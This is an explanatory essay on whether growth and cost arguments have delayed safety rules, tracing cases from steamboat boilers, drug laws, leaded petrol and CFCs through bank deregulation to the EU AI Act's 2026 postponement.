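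The best evidence for allowing driverless cars early was a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly every scenario, starting early saved more lives, often over half a million more across thirty years. In the model, the cars improve with use and come to make up much of the traffic. Neither is certain, and a few notorious early crashes could slow both.

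The model also assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock had calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to show this. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance that it would cover *n* miles without a death is e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000). This chance falls below 5 per cent after about 275 million miles without a death, and showing that the cars are slightly better than humans takes far more miles.

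Anyone claiming that the stalled bills led to deaths would also have to show that the old law kept safer cars off the road. The law mostly did not do this to the most successful company, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo put its system into ordinary cars with steering wheels, which already met federal standards, and ran them as taxis in states that allowed it. The 2,500-vehicle limit mattered to companies that wanted to build vehicles without steering wheels. One of them was Cruise, owned by General Motors, which lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company withheld information from regulators.

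As a rough calculation, suppose the bill had put 100,000 extra driverless taxis on the road, each driving 50,000 miles a year. Human drivers would kill about 60 people over those 5 billion miles, so taxis that were 80 per cent safer would have saved about 48 lives a year. That would have been worthwhile, but it is a small part of the 37,000 annual road deaths, and in 2018 nobody had shown that driverless taxis were that safe.

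The case for deploying driverless cars quickly has become stronger since then. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, and its own researchers reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance. Human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in that many miles, so it was too early to tell whether the cars kill fewer people. If the figures hold up, a rule that keeps such cars out of a city will lead to deaths that the cars would have prevented, and officials can estimate how many.

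### What decides the cost of a rule

Predictions that safety rules would be ruinously expensive or drive away whole industries have usually been wrong. Narrower predictions have often been accurate: that compliance would burden small firms more than large ones, that particular towns and workers would lose out, and that requiring proof of safety before sale would delay good products as well as bad ones.

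The accuracy of cost predictions depends heavily on whether a rule prescribes a result or a method. Firms that can choose their own method tend to find one that officials did not foresee. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight schemes in Harrington and colleagues' working paper that used permits, fees or similar incentives. But when a rule depends on something that nobody can yet make in quantity, such as cellulosic ethanol, regulators can underestimate the cost.

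It also matters whether a cost is fixed or rises with sales. A cost that rises with sales, such as a part fitted to every car, is roughly proportionate for all firms of a given type. A fixed cost, such as a legal department or a long clinical trial, falls hardest on a company with one product and no revenue. Studies that survey surviving firms miss the products that fixed costs prevent, so a low measured cost is less reassuring for an approval rule than for an emission limit.

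The economic harm a rule does depends on the technology it covers. The speed limits of 1865 did little harm to fourteen-ton engines but considerable harm to the first motor cars, and Parliament did not set separate rules for the two until ten years after Benz's patent.

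## What disasters changed and what they did not

Exaggerated forecasts of a safety rule's cost can delay it for years. A disaster changes the argument because it shows everyone the harm that can happen without one. The US Congress passed its first technology safety law for steamboats. Steamboat disasters prompted three laws in 33 years, and only the third created a central inspection service.

### Steamboats, 1824 to 1871

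If the water in a steamboat's boiler ran low, the fire overheated the exposed iron until it gave way. This usually happened at the dock. Captains kept the fire burning during stops to save time, but the pumps that refilled the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes two steamboat disasters that led to no federal safety rule. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers died in the House. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis, and an 1832 bill to require inspections also failed. Opponents, mostly Democrats, held that the Constitution protected boat owners' property from such interference. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Alabama passed an inspection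 law in 1826 and five other states followed, but each law covered only travel within one state.

The *Helen McGregor* explosion led the Treasury to pay the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers read it.

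President Van Buren, though a Democrat, wanted a steamboat safety law, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. In April the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and the House then passed a bill too.

| Law | Disaster before it | What the law added | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1838 | *Moselle*, about 150 dead | Inspectors chosen by local federal judges | Any definition of a safe boiler |
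| 1852 | *Henry Clay*, at least 70 dead | Annual pressure tests, and licences for pilots and engineers | Central control of inspectors, and limits on passenger numbers |
| 1871 | *Sultana*, more than 1,700 dead | A central inspection service that could limit passenger numbers | A reliable check on careless inspectors |

Under the 1838 law, inspectors earned only the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection, which gave them reason to be quick and lenient. The judges who appointed them knew little about boilers, and the law barred judges from choosing anyone with a financial interest in building boilers, which ruled out many experts. The law also presumed that an owner was negligent if a boiler exploded, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

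On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson while racing another boat. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stricter steamboat law 33 days later, but pressure for one had already been building. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, a reference article, counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the preceding eight months. That death toll may be too high, since Langlois and colleagues' figures imply fewer than 400 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 together.

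Much of the groundwork for the 1852 steamboat law was already done. In 1849 a federal report had spread the Franklin Institute's findings in 10,000 copies. Western boat owners wanted a new system, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. The law required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which reveals hidden weaknesses. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, 1992). In return for stricter inspection, the owners got Congress to drop the presumption of negligence.

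Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions, while the 1852 law had a large one. The earlier trend projected 9.5 explosions per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7 and the actual rate was still 2.2, so the 1852 law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

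Explosions per mile travelled fell by about 90 per cent between 1825 and 1852 as pumps, gauges and boiler iron improved, which supported the case against regulation. But people travelled about forty times as far, so the same data imply that yearly deaths from explosions on the western rivers rose from about 30 to about 240. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The legal historian Jerry Mashaw, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, thinks the inspectors "almost certainly" reduced deaths. The drop in explosions came when the tests began, which supports his view.

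In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. It was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler that an honest inspector should have rejected. More than 1,700 people died, the most in any American maritime disaster, but the newspapers were still full of Lincoln's assassination. Congress took six years to create a central steamboat inspection service.

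Ignorance explains much of the 33-year gap between the first law and the third. In 1838 few people in Congress or on the rivers understood why boilers burst, so Congress could not tell inspectors what to look for. By 1852 Congress knew what to test, but it left the work to local officials who could ignore the rules. Even the central service had lapses, and in 1904 one of its inspectors passed the *General Slocum*, an excursion boat with rotten life jackets. About 1,000 people died when it burned in New York weeks later.

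### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

A 1906 law let American officials act against a drug only after it went on sale, and only if it was adulterated or mislabelled. In 1933 the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, drafted a stronger law. Cavers, one of the drafters, recounts the bill's progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, introduced the bill that June and spent five years defending successive versions of it.

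Patent medicine makers wanted to stop officials from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overturn limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit. Publishers feared losing advertising. These objections were mostly about control and the cost to particular trades, but the Depression also hurt the bill. Cavers notes that President Roosevelt gave priority to other laws, and that a food and drug bill did not easily count as an economic recovery measure.

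In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons sold. It had legal grounds to do this only because the company called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

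Cavers thinks the disaster might have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have made it easier to seize the medicine, but none required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Copeland soon introduced a separate bill with that requirement, and a House committee added a similar provision to the main bill. Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* points out, a company could still sell a new drug unless the FDA refused it.

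Scholars of regulation often say that new safety laws follow a tragedy. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this the "tragedy narrative", in which a shocking event rouses the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. Cavers's evidence on the 1938 law supports only part of this narrative. He says most newspapers barely covered the bill, the public never took much interest, and consumer groups were still writing five months after it became law to ask what had happened to it.

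The deaths did not settle the older disputes either. In January 1938, a few months after the poisonings, the House left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as industry preferred, and refused to add stiffer penalties for false claims. In June it voted for the court review that the apple growers wanted, though negotiators later weakened it. The disaster therefore explains the law's requirement to test new drugs, but not most of its other provisions.

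It is harder to say whether the deaths also got the bill passed. Cavers thought some law was always likely. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments but Congress had stalled. The Senate had passed its version in March 1937, and the House did not act until the following year. That timing is consistent with the deaths ending the delay, but it does not prove that they did.

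### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959 because he thought their prices were too high. His bill would have limited their patent rights and required them to prove that their medicines worked. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of it.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, would not accept the company's evidence of safety. But the company had already sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, and according to a Cato Institute paper, the government had virtually no control over such use. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's role, and by October Congress had passed a stronger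 version of Kefauver's bill.

The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective, and banned its sale until the FDA had approved it. It also tightened control over trials and required doctors to get trial patients' consent in most cases. Only the changes to trials dealt directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. The 1938 safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the US market. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have done so, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver had started his work on the law because of drug prices, but Congress dropped his proposed limits on patents.

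The disaster thus helped enact a requirement whose sponsor had written it for a different purpose. Peltzman later blamed that requirement for the fall in new drugs. Supporters of the growth argument can fairly say that alarm over one risk is a poor basis for judging the drawbacks of a rule about another.

### How often disasters lead to new rules

The cases behind the three steamboat laws and the two drug laws are well known because Congress acted, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to a law. The same problem affects much of the research on focusing events. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 86 studies and found that 85 per cent recorded some change in policy. They had searched for articles that discussed both crises and policymaking or policy change, so crises that changed nothing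 are probably missing. They conclude that policy change after a crisis is "neither uniform nor inevitable".

A fairer test includes places where nothing happened. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) followed 85 countries that had reported their progress in preparing for floods, storms and other natural hazards. It compared the disasters of 2007 to 2011 with changes in those reports up to 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and on most measures they improved slightly less.

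The governments rated themselves, and a law can take more than a few years to pass. Natural hazards also differ from dangerous products, since nobody can ban a storm or blame a manufacturer for it. Still, this is evidence against assuming that a bad enough disaster will produce a good rule.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy more than others. An organised group of scientists and engineers brought proposals to Congress after each earthquake, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. A large oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a dispute in Congress that had lasted more than a decade. Nuclear accidents mostly made the two opposing sides more entrenched.

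A disaster is also more likely to change the rules when its cause is clear. Investigators traced the 1937 deaths to one ingredient in one company's drug, while Congress argued about boilers for years without agreeing on why they burst. People must be able to see who was hurt, too. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. Hardly any victims could show that a particular fraud came from that theft, and no federal agency had the main job of protecting personal data. Members of Congress had been proposing data security laws for more than a decade, but none passed.

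Congress gave victims of the Equifax theft the right to freeze their credit records for free, so that thieves could not borrow in their names. The right was part of a 2018 law whose main purpose was to loosen bank rules.

### Bank rules loosened in the name of growth

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to supervise banks with at least $50 billion in assets more strictly. These banks faced regular tests of whether they could survive a recession, and the Fed required the larger ones to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals.

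In 2015 Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, asked a Senate committee to raise the asset threshold above which banks faced stricter rules. He said the rules would divert money from lending to companies that created jobs. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those rules.

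Supporters had a reasonable case that $50 billion was too low, and Barney Frank, a Democrat who had co-written the 2010 law, agreed. But the Congressional Budget Office warned that the change would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing, and estimated that the bill would add $671 million to federal deficits over ten years.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund first estimated at $20 billion.

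In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, who had noticed weaknesses but not made the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also found that looser rules and a change in attitude at the Fed had made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required cash and easily sold assets in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023.

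Defenders of the 2018 law blame the managers and supervisors alone. They point out that the law let the Fed keep strict rules for a bank of this size, so the 2019 changes were the Fed's own choice. The Fed's 2022 test also assumed falling interest rates, so it would have missed the danger. No bank could have met withdrawals of $142 billion in two days from a reserve meant to cover a month of ordinary stress. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that a single board member had produced the review.

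The law's defenders are probably right that the old rules would not have saved the bank once the run began. But those rules might have forced it to hold safer assets months earlier, or at least exposed the problem while there was time to act. The evidence about supervisors is more damaging to the defenders' case. Supervisors had seen much of the problem and, on Barr's account, the policy of lighter regulation discouraged them from insisting on a fix.

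In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the plan, arguing that it would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. In September 2024 Barr outlined a weaker version, which would have exempted most banks below $250 billion from nearly everything except counting unrealised losses on some of their bonds. He left his supervisory post the following February with the rule unfinished, and Congress did not restore the $50 billion threshold.

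## Rules that changed without a disaster

Congress left the looser bank rules in place after Silicon Valley Bank failed, but governments have tightened other safety rules without a disaster. Lawsuits, such as the insurers' case over airbags and the cases over the design of social media platforms, forced some of these changes. Others began when officials measured an invisible harm, when producers found that a rule would benefit them, or when foreign customers stopped buying.

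### Measuring the harm: leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which prevents engine knock. Lead harms the brain, especially in small children, but for decades nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry. The EPA set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that car makers were about to fit to new models.

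Makers of lead additives argued that removing lead from gasoline would harm the economy. In December 1973, during the oil crisis, a full-page newspaper advertisement claimed that removing it would waste a million barrels of oil a day. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that EPA's estimate was 30,000. Petrochemical companies also said the change threatened 14 million jobs, a claim quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*. That figure covered everyone whose job depended directly on petrochemicals, whether or not the job was connected to lead. A federal appeals court upheld EPA's limits on lead in gasoline in 1976, although the agency could then show only a significant risk of harm.

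In 1981 President Reagan made "regulatory relief" a cornerstone of his economic programme. He said that federal rules limited jobs, raised prices and reduced incomes (*Statement by the President on Regulatory Relief*, 1981). According to The Nation, a task force under Vice President George Bush proposed relaxing or ending the limits on lead. Refiners had claimed that the limits cost them as much as $1 billion a year (Fraas, *The Role of Economic Analysis in Shaping Environmental Policy*, 1991). In February 1982 EPA formally asked for comments on loosening them. An official of the Lead Industries Association argued that looser rules would save billions of dollars in the balance of payments, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

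Reagan had announced that the benefits of a rule should exceed its costs, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *The Presidential Task Force on Regulatory Relief*. But when the task force reported billions of dollars in savings from 111 changed or cancelled rules in August 1982, it gave no figure for lost benefits, which its executive director called "almost always negligible", according to the Washington Monthly's *Reagan's Regulatory Report Card* (1982). EPA, however, had evidence that limiting lead had large benefits.

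Between 1976 and 1980, federal health researchers took blood from a large, representative sample of Americans. Refiners halved their use of lead over those years, partly because of EPA's limits. The average amount of lead in people's blood fell almost in parallel, from 16 to less than 10 micrograms per decilitre, according to the appeals court opinion in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), published in the Environmental Law Reporter.

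Lead in petrol and lead in blood could have fallen together by chance, so researchers looked for patterns that only petrol could explain. Blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more, but exposure to lead from paint and food stayed much the same all year. The link held when statisticians allowed for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. In some experiments, researchers changed the mix of lead isotopes in petrol so that they could recognise it in people's blood. These studies suggested that petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. A national survey could show the connection on average, although no single family could have shown where its child's lead came from, just as most victims of the Equifax theft could not trace a fraud to it.

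EPA tightened its limits on lead in petrol in October 1982 instead of relaxing them. The old rule had limited the average lead content across all petrol, so as sales of unleaded grew, refiners could have put more lead into each leaded gallon. The new rule allowed 1.1 grams of lead in a leaded gallon, and EPA expected it to reduce lead use in 1990 by 58 per cent compared with the old rule.

Factors besides the evidence contributed to the reversal. The Washington Monthly attributes it to powerful public opposition. Refiners were also divided, because large companies had been meeting the 1973 rule's final limit since October 1980 while small ones had looser limits. When small refiners challenged the new rule in court, Exxon, Texaco, Gulf and Sun defended it. The court upheld the 1.1-gram limit in 1983.

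### The 1985 study

Lead use then fell more slowly than officials had predicted, because drivers were putting the cheaper leaded petrol into about 16 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded. In its next announcement, EPA (1985) expected refiners to use 67 per cent more lead in 1988 than it had forecast in 1982. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) is a study by economists at the agency of what a much lower limit would cost and what it would be worth. They simulated American refineries on a computer under the existing limit and under the lower one, and used the difference in refining cost as their estimate of the rule's cost.

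Fraas, who reviewed EPA's rules at the White House budget office, gives the totals for 1985 to 1992.

| Item | Billions of 1983 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Children's health and schooling | 2.5 |
| Less pollution from damaged catalytic converters | 1.1 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 4.1 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.8 |
| **Total benefits** | **8.5** |
| **Total refining costs** | **2.6** |

Schwartz and colleagues estimated that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which federal health officials recommended further tests. They put the benefit at $3,500 per child, counting medical care and extra teaching for those who would need it. The figure left out lasting damage and any harm to children already below the threshold, so it was probably too low.

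The maintenance savings are the largest benefit in the table and the weakest estimate. Fraas points out that if unleaded petrol saved drivers so much on spark plugs, exhausts and oil changes, they should have switched to it in the 1970s without a rule. Either they did not know about the savings or EPA had exaggerated them. Even without the maintenance and fuel savings, the remaining benefits come to $3.6 billion, which is $1 billion more than the cost.

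Schwartz and colleagues also had new evidence that lead raises blood pressure, and calculated that the rule might prevent about 5,000 deaths among middle-aged white men in 1986. Including these deaths would have made the estimated benefits several times larger. EPA left the blood pressure evidence out of the decision because other scientists had not had time to examine it.

Opponents also objected that older engines needed lead to protect their valves. In response, the EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) cited an army trial that switched 7,600 vehicles, including trucks and tractors, to unleaded petrol for three years. Only three vehicles developed the predicted kind of wear. EPA still allowed a little lead for engines that might need it.

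In March 1985 EPA reduced the limit on lead in petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon from July and 0.1 from January 1986, a cut of about 90 per cent. Refiners that cut lead early could save their unused allowances for later or sell them. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) found that this trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform rule, but probably led to more violations. The refiners had claimed that the old limits would cost up to $1 billion a year. EPA estimated the cost of the far stricter new limit at $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million by 1992. Leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in the United States in 1996.

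### Producers who wanted a rule: CFCs

The large refiners defended a limit they already met. American makers of CFCs went further and asked for international limits on a product they were still selling. These gases were then used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but most European countries did not. When EPA proposed in 1980 to cap the production of CFCs for all uses, producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The alliance argued that the cap would hurt growth because thousands of businesses and billions of dollars of equipment depended on CFCs. EPA let the proposal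 lapse after Reagan took office. DuPont, the world's largest producer, then stopped most of its research on substitutes.

In September 1986 the alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon called for a worldwide limit on emissions.

One pressure on American companies was the prospect of rules that bound only them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide whether to regulate. In early 1987 senators introduced bills to cut American CFC production even if other countries did not act. After the spray can ban, European companies had kept selling to a market that their American rivals had lost. An international treaty would bind the Europeans too, so the competitiveness argument now favoured a rule that covered everyone.

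Substitutes also mattered, but DuPont did not have one ready to sell when it backed limits on CFCs, contrary to a popular account. It had shelved its research, and in 1986 it said that substitutes would take about five years and cost several times as much as CFCs. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont had little reason to finish the research without a rule. It also risked little, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Smaller producers that depended on CFCs had less to gain from a rule.

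The science had also become stronger. Sales of CFCs were growing again, and a large international assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth would cause serious ozone loss. British scientists had reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs caused this ozone hole, so its discovery was not a clear focusing event. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not base the treaty on it. The hole probably still made the public and politicians take the issue more seriously.

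The government's own economic analysis mattered most inside the Reagan administration, where some officials tried to weaken the American position in the spring of 1987. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the cost of controls with the value of preventing skin cancer deaths and found that the benefits were far greater, even using industry's cost figures. Reagan approved a strong position in June.

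The EPA later estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion. The benefits would be smaller if the country acted alone, about $1.4 trillion, because other countries would keep emitting. These totals depend heavily on how economists value deaths decades away. Even so, the estimated benefits of acting alone were more than sixty times the cost, so the fear of losing business to Europe was a poor reason to wait for a treaty, though that fear helped produce one.

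In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years. The treaty also banned members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries and selling back to members.

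DuPont's support did not at first extend to ending CFC production. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop, saying that the evidence did not justify it. Later that month scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont promised to phase out production. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and later brought the date forward.

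### Foreign buyers: American pork

Nobody in the CFC talks had the power to refuse American goods until the treaty existed. A century earlier, European governments had used that power against American pork. Italy, France, Germany and several other countries banned it between 1879 and 1883, saying it carried trichinae, tiny worms that can make people seriously ill. Germans often ate pork raw or lightly cured, so the worms were more dangerous to them than to Americans, most of whom cooked it.

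The European bans on American pork were partly protectionist, as American officials said, because European farmers disliked competing with cheap imports. But the officials' assurances that the meat was safe did not reopen the markets, because no federal inspector had checked it. American packers and farmers wanted their customers back, so they supported federal inspection.

Congress passed a limited law in 1890 that let inspectors certify salted pork and bacon for export. European governments thought it too weak, and in 1891 Congress passed a stronger one that provided for inspecting live animals before slaughter. Government staff also began examining export pork under microscopes. Germany lifted its ban that September, and other countries soon lifted theirs. The inspections were one reason, and a US threat to tax German sugar was another.

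The competitiveness argument supported a safety rule here, but it also limited whom the rule protected. Inspectors used microscopes to check pork for worms only if it was going to a country that demanded the test, while Americans ate pork that nobody had examined. Exporters could satisfy their foreign customers without changing what they sold at home.

Americans gained protection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of Sinclair's account. Roosevelt held back their report to pressure the packers, who feared losing sales at home and in Europe. When he released part of it in June, those sales fell sharply.

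The packers had opposed the new inspection bill at first. They now had reason to want a government stamp on their meat, but still fought over the bill's terms. They persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for inspection, at up to $3 million a year, and to drop a requirement to print the packing date on cans. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big packers had favoured federal inspection all along because it helped them export and burdened smaller rivals. Their fight over the bill suggests that they wanted inspection only on their own terms. The scandal did more than foreign demand to extend inspection to meat sold to Americans, although it exposed dirty factories rather than a mass poisoning.

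### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel explained in general terms how trade can spread stricter rules. He called this the California effect, the opposite of the race to the bottom that Allen feared in finance.

California began limiting car exhaust in the 1960s because of its smog, and Congress let it keep limits stricter than the national ones. The state's market was too large for car makers to ignore, and once they had designed cars to meet its rules, it was often cheaper to build the same cars for other states. Companies that had already paid for the technology lost less if their rivals had to use it too. In 1990 Congress set national limits close to California's. German car makers, who sold many cars in the United States, similarly supported stricter European limits in the 1980s, while French and Italian makers of small cars resisted them.

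This needs a large, rich market that insists on the strict rule, and companies that would rather comply than leave that market. It also needs someone to extend the rule, usually an alliance of companies that already comply and campaigners who want stricter protection. It works best for rules about the product itself. A country can refuse a polluting car at its border, but it is harder to judge how a foreign factory treats its workers, so Vogel did not expect the effect to raise labour standards in the same way.

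Strict rules in a large market do not always spread. The EU banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones in 1989. American producers set up a separate supply of hormone-free beef for Europe, and the American government responded with tariffs instead of a similar ban. Car makers may also prefer a weaker national rule to a strict state one. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to follow a compromise with California on emissions, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration's attempt to end the state's powers. Federal law can also remove a state's power to set strict rules, and its market then cannot raise standards in the rest of the country. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling the federal permission for several of California's vehicle rules, including its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and the state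 sued.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. In her account, companies often apply EU rules worldwide even if no other government adopts them. Other governments may copy the rules later, sometimes because companies that already comply ask them to.

Bradford sets out five conditions for companies to adopt EU rules worldwide. The EU needs a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and the political will to make the rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers. Investors, by contrast, can move their money. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London. Finally, following one standard everywhere must be cheaper or more practical for a company than running a separate version for Europe.

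The last condition explains why Microsoft and Facebook responded in opposite ways to the EU's data protection law. In 2018 Microsoft said it would offer the main rights in the law to its customers worldwide. A month earlier, Facebook had decided to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, where the law would not protect them. Both companies wanted to stay in Europe, but Facebook could separate its users by changing a contract.

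American farms have long been able to raise some pigs without ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner and that the EU and China ban. Grain is harder to keep separate, as the StarLink episode had shown. For years many producers raised pigs this way only for particular customers. Then a disease destroyed much of China's pig herd, and Chinese demand for imported pork soared. In 2019 the American packers Tyson and JBS announced that they would stop accepting pigs raised on ractopamine, which also changed what their American customers ate. The additive remained legal in the United States, so if the Chinese market shrank, no American safety rule would stop the packers from accepting such pigs again.

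## The growth argument in AI rule-making, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, hoped that other countries would copy it, as many had copied the EU's data protection law. But in June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's central duties, weeks before the first were due to apply. By then the US government had spent a year trying to stop American states from regulating AI.

In 2023 governments were moving towards stricter rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI then openly supported licensing for the most powerful models. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and in November Britain held the first international AI safety summit. But in May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before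 a release would be "disastrous".

President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it and declared a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". CSIS attributes the federal government's change of position to concern that too much regulation would slow AI development.

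### New dates for Europe's high-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must assess risks, test the systems, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. Some of these systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay these duties for two years so that Europe could compete. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be "no stop the clock". In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, also asked for a pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

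Officials committed to a deadline in public, heard the growth argument and reversed themselves within five months. That sequence is rare, so this case is better evidence of the argument's influence than most. But the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason for the delay. Parliament approved the bill in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

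| Provision | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for high-risk systems used in decisions such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
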